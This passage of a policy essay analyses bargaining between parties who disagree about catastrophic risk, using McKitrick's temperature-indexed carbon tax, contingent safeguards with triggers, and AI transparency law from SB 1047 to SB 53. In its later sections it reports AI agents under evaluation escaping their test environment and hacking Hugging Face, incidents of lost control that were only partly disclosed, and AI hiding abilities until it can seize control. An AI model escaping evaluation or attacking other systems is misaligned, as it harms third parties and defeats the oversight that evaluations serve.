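| A loses 40 because the race speeds up | 69.5 | 10.5 | 50.5 |

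If A is right about the danger, B is being paid to accept protection that it also needs, and the payment grows as A becomes more afraid. The philosopher John Rawls objected that dividing benefits by the strength of each side's threats is not justice. Poor countries in the pandemic talks face this problem when they bargain with countries that could make their own vaccines in an emergency. The Multilateral Fund is easier to defend, because the countries that had produced most of the CFCs paid those that had produced few.

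Changing the default can shift the burden to the other side. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose operating rules expire unless the major powers approve an extension. Without one, the chips either stop working or fall back to restrictive rules. Each power would have a veto, and they note that some might welcome this as leverage for stricter safety or fairer sharing of benefits. Suppose the restrictive rules were equivalent to the safeguards. If they were lifted, B would gain 19 and A would lose 80, so B could not offer A enough to agree. The safeguards would stay and A would pay nothing, leaving B 49.5 worse off than under the Nash payment. But B could foresee this and demand the 49.5 before agreeing to install the chips.

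## Carbon taxes and other climate plans that adjust to the evidence

A treaty usually settles the safeguards and payments while the parties still disagree about the danger. Under a contingent policy, they agree only on a rule for how strict the policy will be, depending on later evidence. The economist Ross McKitrick, a prominent critic of mainstream climate science, devised such a rule for carbon emissions. *Calling the Carbon Bluff* (McKitrick 2007) proposes a tax that rises and falls with the measured temperature of the atmosphere.

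### A tax that follows the temperature

McKitrick chose the tropical troposphere, the air up to about 15 km above the tropics. Climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm this region earlier and more strongly than the surface. McKitrick argued that other causes, such as a brighter sun, would not produce the same pattern. Two teams, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), estimate its temperature from satellite data. The tax, in dollars per tonne, is

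20 × *T*,

where *T* is the average of the two teams' figures over the past three years, in degrees Celsius above the 1979–1998 mean. In May 2007 UAH's figure was 0.18 and RSS's was 0.29, which gave a tax of $4.70. Governments would update the rate every year, spend all the revenue on cutting other taxes, and set no cap on emissions.

The table extends the formula to 2100 under three rates of warming. The first is the trend McKitrick reported for the previous decade, and the other two are the low and high ends of the range he took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

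| Warming per decade | Rise in the tax per decade | Tax in 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08°C | $1.60 | about $20 |
| 0.2°C | $4 | about $42 |
| 1.2°C | $24 | about $228 |

Sceptics should therefore expect the tax to stay small, and those who think the sun will cool the planet could expect a subsidy for emissions. People who expect rapid warming should expect a tax high enough to drive out fossil fuels. They should also expect it to influence investment early, because a company building a power plant considers the tax it will pay 10 or 20 years later. Nobody can change the rate by exaggerating, since the formula doesn't use anyone's estimate.

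McKitrick and Lee (2017), in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, modelled how people would vote on a carbon tax tied to temperature. Support for a fixed tax schedule falls as voters' beliefs about warming diverge. The temperature rule keeps its majority however much they disagree, because each voter expects the tax to move roughly as they would like. The rule can also survive some dishonest voting. But this works only if voters would want a higher tax after seeing more warming. Someone who opposes carbon taxes in all circumstances may vote for the rule because they expect it to do nothing.

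### Noise, delay and the starting rate

The economist Robert Murphy objected on the blog MasterResource that temperatures fluctuate naturally. A tax that rose steeply with temperature could do needless economic damage during a warm spell, while one that rose gently could stay too low if a few years of natural cooling hid real warming. McKitrick replied that averaging over several years removes most of the noise. With the three-year average, a single year 0.3°C above trend raises the tax by $2, which would hardly hurt the economy. But five years of warming at the low end of the forecasts would also add only $2, so the formula responds slowly to the trend it is meant to track.

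Delay is a more serious problem, because no later tax can prevent emissions that have already happened. McKitrick answered that investors look ahead, and that a market could help them do so. Governments would auction certificates that exempt the holder from the tax on one tonne in a given future year, and the price would show how much warming traders expected. McKitrick's overview of the *temperature indexed tax* reports a proof, with Elmira Aliakbari, that this forecast would be unbiased. A post on Econlib suggested basing the tax on the price of temperature futures, so that it would rise as soon as expectations did, but large emitters would then have a reason to push that price down. *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy* (Lemoine 2022) has since proposed markets designed to measure and price the climate damage itself.

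Expected future taxes can influence decisions about new power plants, but only if investors believe that later governments will keep to the formula. Drivers and the owners of existing plants mostly respond to today's price. Murphy doubted that Congress would cut a tax that brought in $100 billion a year merely because temperatures had fallen. The repeated withdrawal of the social cost of carbon suggests that governments might just as easily cancel an increase.

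The starting rate also favours one side. *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (Murphy 2010) describes the reverse of McKitrick's tax, which starts at $100 a ton and falls by 1% of that rate for every 1% by which warming falls short of the IPCC models' forecast. If warming were half the forecast, the tax would be $50. By McKitrick's reasoning, honest sceptics should welcome this tax too, since they expect it to fall. They would probably refuse it, just as worried people refuse a tax that starts at $4.70, because each group would have to live with its opponents' policy until the evidence came in. McKitrick had told Murphy that he saw his own tax as close to "doing nothing", because he expected it to start low and taper off.

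Even the opening rate was unclear. The 2007 essay applied it to each tonne of "carbon equivalent" but justified it with estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if the rate applied to carbon, the tax would be only $1.28 per tonne of carbon dioxide. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (McKitrick, 2013) suggested starting at about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

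### Who reads the thermometer

The two satellite teams' figures would have produced quite different taxes for 2007, $3.60 using UAH's alone and $5.80 using RSS's alone. Averaging them halves the effect of an error by either team, but any revision of their methods would still change every emitter's bill. According to McKitrick, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that none of the temperature records was good enough for this purpose. McKitrick answered that scientists should then improve the records before anyone imposed a policy. Until they did, there would be no policy, which is what sceptics want.

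The Register's *Hitch climate tax to the ACTUAL CLIMATE, says top economist* (2013) reports that when McKitrick presented the idea at the House of Lords in 2013, audience members proposed other indices. Bryony Worthington, who had helped to write Britain's Climate Change Act, suggested melting Arctic ice. Chris Rapley, a former head of the British Antarctic Survey, preferred the heat content of the oceans, which absorb about 90% of the extra energy. McKitrick thought the Arctic too small and variable, and the oceans too slow. Each index has scientific arguments for it, but the parties can also see how each has behaved so far, and will tend to prefer one they expect to move in their favour.

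Tampering is another risk. Readers of Murphy's article asked who could be trusted to take the temperature, and a commenter on MetaFilter's *Trusting Nature as the Climate Referee* (2011) worried that industry would interfere with the measurements. These are only readers' comments, but if billions of dollars depended on the index, it would need independent auditors and fixed rules for revising the data.

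### Why no government adopted it

McKitrick's conditions made it hard to win support for the tax. Governments would have had to abolish their other carbon regulations and return all the revenue through tax cuts. In a foreword to the 2013 paper, the economist David Henderson admitted that no government was seriously considering relying on a single carbon tax. Henderson chaired the academic council of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, the sceptical think tank that published the paper. *The T3 Tax* (Climate Audit, 2007), by another supporter, called the chance of adoption "negligible" because the tax offered nothing to lobbyists and brokers.

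Supporters of strong climate policy had a more basic reason to distrust the plan. They would have given up existing rules for a tax of a few dollars a tonne, and the man who proposed it had written that the ideal carbon tax was zero and that he expected the tax to reach zero under his formula. People who disliked new taxes had little reason to campaign for the plan either, since they could have no tax at all.

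Several American carbon tax bills introduced between 2017 and 2020 included automatic adjustments, but none became law. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes provisions intended to give more certainty about emissions, including ones that adjust the tax rate. Adjusting the rate corrects a tax that is cutting emissions too slowly, but it does not settle whether emissions are dangerous, so it gives a sceptic no more reason to vote for the bill.

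### Acting before the answer is known

Starting low and waiting for evidence, as a temperature tax does, is not always the best response to uncertainty. In *Endogenous Risks and Learning in Climate Change Decision Analysis*, O'Neill, Ermoliev and Ermolieva note that people often present climate policy as a choice between acting now and waiting to learn more, citing 1992 work by Alan Manne and Richard Richels. Modellers use "act-then-learn" models, which Manne and Richels helped to develop, to look for the best combination of the two. They assume that the uncertainty will end on some future date, work out the best policy from then on for each possible answer, and find the first step that minimises the expected cost of the whole plan.

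Suppose that warming, if it proves dangerous, will require 10 units of emission cuts, and that the cost of cuts in each period is the square of their size. Someone who puts the probability of danger at *p* and cuts *x* now expects to pay

*x*² + *p* × (10 − *x*)².

The expected cost is smallest when *x* = 10*p* / (1 + *p*). With A's credence of 20%, the best first step is to cut 1.7 units, followed by 8.3 more if the danger is real. The expected cost is then 16.7, compared with 20 for doing nothing until the answer arrives and 30 for cutting 5 units now, as if the danger were certain. With B's credence of 0.2%, the best first step is to cut only 0.02 units. A and B therefore disagree about what to do today, even though they agree completely about what to do once they know the answer.

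Gary Yohe ran a calculation of this kind in the 1990s, assuming that all the uncertainty would be gone by 2020, and found support for modest early emissions cuts. A comparison of several models showed that even severe but unlikely outcomes raised the best carbon tax only a little. But in *Hedging and tolerable windows*, Yohe required the policy to keep both the amount and the speed of warming within tight limits, and hedging against the cost of staying within them seemed to justify unusually severe early action.

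In the example, if society can cut at most 6 units in the second period, it must cut 4 now to keep a total of 10 possible, whether the probability of the danger is 20% or 0.2%. B could fairly reply that cutting 4 units now is too much to do just to keep that option open against a 0.2% risk. Yohe's date of 2020 also proved optimistic, since Clark's memorandum still treated human influence on the climate as uncertain in 2025.

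Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, find that the best carbon price would normally rise with income, but that it no longer tracks income when people learn about climate impacts or see none. Uneventful years are also evidence, so a well-designed rule would respond to them as well as to bad years.

### Pricing carbon when the sceptics may be right

van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017), in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, asked how much a policymaker should lower the carbon price to allow for the possibility that mainstream climate science is wrong. They ran Nordhaus's DICE model in two versions. In one, emissions warm the planet as most scientists expect. In the other, future emissions have no effect, and past emissions and natural causes raise the temperature by at most 1.3°C. The table shows the gain in welfare as a percentage of one year's world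 output, compared with leaving carbon unpriced in the first version.

| | Price carbon | Do not price carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream science is right | 17% | 0% |
| The deniers are right | 34% | 41% |

Wrongly pricing carbon costs 7% of a year's output, and wrongly leaving it unpriced costs 17%. If these are the only two options, a policymaker should price carbon unless the deniers have more than about a 70% chance of being right. The minimax regret and maximin rules also favour pricing it. If damage rises more steeply at high temperatures, wrongly leaving carbon unpriced costs 189% of a year's output, while wrongly pricing it still costs only 12%.

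A policymaker who can choose any price should lower it roughly in proportion to the chance that the deniers are right. The best price for 2020 is $21.1 per tonne of carbon dioxide if that chance is zero, $19.1 if it is 10%, $10.8 if it is 50% and $4.4 if it is 80%. If McKitrick's original opening rate of $4.70 was also per tonne of carbon dioxide, it suits someone who is already about 80% sure that the deniers are right, which quantifies Murphy's complaint.

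The result helps people with moderate doubts compromise, because even substantial doubt leaves most of the policy in place. It helps A and B less, because a policymaker who gave mainstream climate science only a 0.2% chance of being right, the same probability B gives an AI catastrophe, would want a carbon price of about four cents.

### A trigger for A and B

B might still accept safeguards that started only after a warning. Suppose the parties agree on a trigger that would start the safeguards automatically, as AI companies' thresholds are meant to do. A thinks the trigger is 50% likely to fire, and B thinks it is 2% likely. The safeguards still cost 20 and halve the risk, but the parties pay for them only if the trigger fires. Let *w* be the share of catastrophes for which the trigger would fire early enough for the safeguards to work.

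A expects the plan to prevent a loss of 20% × *w* × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100*w*, at an expected cost of 50% × 20 = 10. B expects it to prevent a loss of *w*, at an expected cost of 0.4. A therefore expects to gain 100*w* − 10, and B expects to gain *w* − 0.4.

| Share of catastrophes with a timely warning | A's gain | B's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +90 | +0.6 |
| 90% | +80 | +0.5 |
| 50% | +40 | +0.1 |
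| 40% | +30 | 0 |
| 20% | +10 | −0.2 |
| 0% | −10 | −0.4 |
| Immediate safeguards, for comparison | +80 | −19 |

Both accept the plan if *w* is at least 0.4. In general, a party with credence *p* that gives the trigger a probability *f* of firing will accept if

*p* × *w* / *f* > *c* / (*L* × *r*).

The right-hand side is the usual decision threshold, which is 4% here. The left-hand side is the party's credence, after the trigger has fired, in a catastrophe that the safeguards could still help prevent. This is 40% × *w* for A and 10% × *w* for B. The parties can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred today, as long as the same observation would bring both above 4%. B would then have its own reason to keep the promise. If *w* is 0.9, B's credence after the trigger would be 9%, and B would expect the safeguards to be worth 25 more than they cost.

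A prefers the trigger to immediate safeguards only if *w* is at least 0.9. Below that, A would want safeguards even if the trigger never fired, because its credence would still be above 4%. When *w* is 0.5, A's credence stays at 20% whether or not the trigger fires. A would still sign, because it prefers a 50% chance of safeguards to no chance.

A could also pay B to start at once. Compared with the trigger plan, immediate safeguards are worth 90 − 100*w* more to A and 18.6 + *w* less to B. If *w* is 0.5, any payment between 19.1 and 40 would leave both better off than under the trigger plan. If *w* is above about 0.71, A's extra gain is too small to compensate B, and the trigger plan is the better joint choice.

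When *w* is 0.4, B is only just willing to sign, and A still sees a 12% chance of a catastrophe without a timely warning, three times the threshold. Someone who fears an AI system that hides its abilities until it can seize control will think *w* is low, and should use their bargaining power to get immediate measures. The parties can also try to raise *w* through better monitoring, or by preparing early so that the response takes less time, as with the proposed swine flu stockpile. Each percentage point added to *w* is worth 1 unit to A but only 0.01 to B, so A should expect to pay for most of this work.

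### Conditional plans and side bets

A and B could also reach an agreement by betting on whether the trigger fires. Say B pays A 10 if it fires, and A pays B 5 if it doesn't. A expects to gain 2.5 and B expects to gain 4.7, so both would accept the bet. But the bet doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and whatever one wins, the other loses.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test that separates such bets from useful agreements. A change passes if it meets two conditions:

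- Everyone it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would prefer it if they all held those same beliefs.

They illustrate the test with two people who each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two in three and the other thinks it is one in three. Both like the bet, but it fails the test because no shared probability could make both expect to win. A founder who gives a start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor who gives it a 30% chance can share the project without betting against each other. The investor puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Both would expect to gain at any shared probability of success above one in six.

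The trigger plan passes when *w* is above 0.4. A and B face the same costs and losses, so either party's beliefs would then justify the plan to both. The side bet fails because A gains only if the trigger has more than a one-in-three chance of firing, and B gains only if the chance is lower. This difference matters most when the trigger fires. Both parties then want the safeguards under the plan, but under the bet B owes 10 and gets nothing in return, so B has a reason to dispute the evidence or refuse to pay.

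A deal can also contain a bet. The Nash payment of 49.5 for immediate safeguards passes the test, because both parties would gain if A were right about the risk. If A instead promises to pay 52 only if no catastrophe occurs, both prefer that to the Nash payment. But A gains from the switch only if the original risk is above 9.6%, and B gains only if it is below. The switch adds no protection and is purely a bet on whether the safeguards will be enough.

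The test is deliberately lenient, because the shared probabilities can be ones that nobody holds. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 units or invest them in a joint project. The project returns 3 to Abigail alone in one state of the world, 3 to Bart alone in a second, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both invest. The project passes the test because both would expect to gain if the three states were equally likely, although each is sure that the third will not happen. It would not pass a stricter test by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, which uses only the parties' own beliefs and mixtures of them. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original definition may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on a single probability.

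McKitrick's tax could be either a conditional plan or a bet. It is a conditional plan if sceptics and activists both want a high tax when warming is fast and a low one when it is slow, and a shared forecast could then justify it to both. But suppose the sceptics lose 10 if the tax rises and gain 1 if it stays low, because it has replaced other rules, while the activists gain 10 if it rises and lose 1 if it stays low. Both might sign, each expecting warming to match their own forecast. On average, though, the activists gain only if the chance of a rise is above one in eleven, and the sceptics only if it is below. Whichever side lost this bet would have a strong reason to repeal the tax.

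## Agreement on AI transparency, from a joint statement to California law

A trigger works only if somebody observes the evidence and reports it. Parties who can't agree on how to respond to a warning may still agree that AI companies must disclose what they find. Two groups with opposite expectations of AI agreed on this in November 2025. California had enacted a disclosure law in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill.

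### Two views of AI and one statement

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. They expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very rapidly, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the same team at the AI Futures Project, puts the start of that process two to ten years away.

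That essay responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who want to keep extinction estimates out of policy. Their "AI as Normal Technology", published in the same month as "AI 2027", compares AI to electricity and predicts gradual change, because businesses and institutions adapt slowly however fast the models improve. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

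The AI Futures Project disputes both points. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. For example, hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also doubts that control without alignment would be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in a middle position between the two views. Each view rests on a different account of how technology affects society, so a mixture could be inconsistent. Narayanan and Kapoor think agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs.

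The joint text grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, which Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini then wrote a first draft from conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* contains the result. The signatories agree on these policies, among others:

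- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate the systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside safety researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models.
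- Governments should watch for rapid progress in secret, and news of capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

The two sides want to prevent secret progress for different reasons. Kokotajlo and his colleagues fear an "intelligence explosion" inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow any such process, but agree that secrecy would hinder oversight.

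The statement proposes no pause, no licences for training or releasing models, and no limit on computing power. It also doesn't specify what should happen if an auditor finds a dangerous system, a gap that AI companies' own thresholds are meant to fill. One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The signatories had no list yet, but they were working on measures that would show which future was emerging.

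### The shared forecasts a year later

The signatories also made joint forecasts. Several refer to "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

| Shared forecast, November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI could outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved |
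| Before strong AGI, AI can't work alone for long periods | Doubtful: one system found a major proof on the third day of a run |
| In early 2029, AI still can't independently discover new science | Failed |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Open, but the "AI 2027" side has become much less confident |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029 | Open, and still plausible |

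The forecast about science failed more than two years early. In November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson 2026) reports that human experts have gone through and understood the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month, as did a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three computer scientists who published the algorithm wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

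The joint forecast made no exception for mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could still fairly defend their wider theory by arguing that mathematics needs no experiments, so these results don't test their claim that the real world limits the pace of progress. They had also warned readers not to doubt their view because of a single breakthrough.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how far the other side's forecasts have moved. All of its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. When they signed the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Those dates were later than their April 2025 medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031, so their forecasts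 have moved in both directions.

Reliability has improved less than one might expect from the proofs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on close variants of a question.

None of this gives either side a reason to abandon the shared policies. The signatories chose measures they thought sensible in any future, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect even fast technical progress to take effect slowly. People who expect automated AI research in 2027 should want audits and early warnings more than before.

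But they also have less reason to be satisfied with audits and warnings. In 2025 both sides expected governments to have several years to gather evidence before having to decide on anything drastic. If the new forecasts are right, most of that time has gone, and the two sides might not agree that it had run out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" within a decade. But they think that whether a system counts as strong AGI depends partly on its environment, so success in a laboratory would not settle the matter.

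### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators had to reach agreement with companies and politicians who had more at stake. In August 2024, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that was still before the legislature. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". The bill passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

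Newsom also convened a group of AI researchers and other experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage and disclose their own risks and the government checks their claims. In July, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt a second bill, SB 53, around those recommendations, as he described in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

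OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53 too, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after industry pressure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the two bills using those accounts, a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, and ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*.

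| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Test models and determine whether they could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure | Publish whether and how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down promptly | No requirement |
| Incidents | Report all safety incidents | Report certain critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
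| Liability | Companies liable for harm their models cause | Fines for breaking the law's own rules |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no standard for managing it. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These companies must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 forbids materially false statements about such risks.

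Several details made the law milder still. Legislators cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. Late amendments limited whistleblower protection to fewer employees, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state will publish its own summary from 2027, but Johnson (2025) reports that the summary will not identify the models involved.

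Wiener therefore made the largest concessions, giving up audits, the shutdown requirement and liability to get a law Newsom would sign. Newsom accepted binding duties to disclose and could still say that California had protected innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there were no comprehensive federal rules. Even the libertarian Reason Foundation partly approved, as the title of its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests. OpenAI changed its position only a year later, after its own systems had attacked another company.

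### The first year of SB 53

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a new coding model without keeping its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Before SB 53, breaking such commitments would not have violated a law on AI safety.

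The harder test came in July, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law requires reports only of certain incidents outside an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

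OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential data. This requirement closely matches the Hugging Face attack but leaves out many other ways developers could lose control of a model. The request may reflect real concern, a wish to influence rules that were coming anyway, or both.

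On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But Bonta alleges at the outset that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public about its safeguards, and that case doesn't require a law on AI.

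Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta had subpoenaed the company in September. The larger number therefore came from an investigation rather than from routine reports under SB 53.

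### Accepting a rule for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described agreements like these in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people often accept the same rule without agreeing on the principle behind it. Some want to protect endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because losing species might make ecosystems unstable, and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can pass a law without settling which reason is right. People who lose a particular decision also lose less, because nobody has asked them to give up their deeper beliefs.

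This differs from spurious unanimity, in which people support the same action because of beliefs that contradict each other. Agreement on transparency can come close to that. A wants disclosure because it expects alarming results, and B may accept it because it expects reassuring results. They can't both be right, but the disclosures will help to show which of them is, and either result could be useful to both.

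Suppose a disclosure rule has an 80% chance of producing an alarming finding if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 2% chance if AI is safe. Assume the finding would come early enough for the safeguards to work, and that A and B would adopt the safeguards only if both then wanted them.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence now | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an alarming finding | 17.6% | 2.2% |
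| Credence after the finding | 91% | 7.4% |
| Credence if there is no finding | 4.9% | 0.04% |
| Value of the rule, before its own cost | 76.5 | 0.37 |

After an alarming finding, both parties' credences are above the 4% threshold, so they adopt the safeguards. If the rule costs less than 0.37 units, each party expects to gain from it given its own beliefs. The rule also passes the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues, because both parties would expect to gain from it if they shared B's credence.

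A finding only ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one would be too weak to raise B to the threshold, so neither party would gain from the rule.

### Whether such agreements are too cheap

Critics can object that people with different beliefs will agree only on measures that cost almost nothing. The example supports this objection, since B will spend at most 0.37 units on disclosure, less than 2% of the cost of the safeguards. SB 53 does too, since its fines are small and it sets no safety standard. The Reason Foundation worries that even the law's disclosure duties could become a formality, because large developers must file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

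The joint statement is evidence against this criticism. Its signatories disagree about AI as deeply as anyone in California did, yet they endorsed independent audits, which SB 53 leaves out, and a ban on giving current AI control of critical systems. So disagreement about the risk can't be the only reason the law is so mild. The signatories did not have to pay for the audits or win votes for them, while the companies that lobbied against SB 53 would have borne its costs. In the example, A could overcome this resistance by paying for disclosure, which is worth about 200 times as much to A as to B.

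Narayanan and Kapoor think even the easy measures will be very hard to carry out, and that if people fail at those, there is little hope for the radical measures their opponents want. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, though someone who expects AI research to be automated next year will doubt there is time to try the easy measures first.

### Whether they only postpone the dispute

Wiener now says that he and other supporters of SB 1047 were right about the risks, and he believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Two members of Congress who opposed it, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

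Nobody can know whether the audits in SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, but they might have uncovered more about it. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate on condition that they look only at events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A company would find it harder to set such terms for an auditor required by law.

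Still, SB 1047 had already failed when legislators took up SB 53, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all. Supporters of SB 53 also reply that disclosure helps policymakers prepare for the next decision. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence about the risks while leaving companies some freedom in how to manage them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes disclosure as the information infrastructure that later policy will need.

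This reply was only half right in 2026, because evidence did change policy but little of the most important evidence came from SB 53. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack, OpenAI chose to disclose it, outside researchers investigated with the company's permission, and Bonta obtained the count of more than 80 incidents.

The two-party example shows why such gaps matter. If the rule revealed only a third of the alarming findings, about the share of OpenAI's incidents that the company had made public, it would be worth 25.5 to A and 0.12 to B. The absence of alarming findings would also reassure A much less, lowering its credence from 20% to only 15.6% instead of 4.9%. A would have good reason to keep demanding safeguards, and B could still point out that nobody had reported a problem.

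SB 53 may have helped less directly, by making officials explain in public why such a serious incident did not count and by giving legislators and companies a specific text to amend. In September, Newsom signed two laws on auditing. One creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and the other a register of auditors, starting in 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither requires companies to be audited.

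Newsom went further with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites both AI agents that had defeated companies' security controls and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Under the recommendations that followed on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

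New York and Illinois have followed the earlier, milder model by adopting rules similar to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. A company that has to write a safety framework for one state can give it to others with little extra work, so this consensus may spread easily without getting any stronger.

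More evidence will not bring agreement if people interpret it differently, as the forecasters did when they considered very rapid economic growth. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has no established process for forming scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to develop one modelled on the IPCC's, in which authors discuss their differences at length and record any that remain. Such a process could help A and B decide in advance how alarming a given finding would be.

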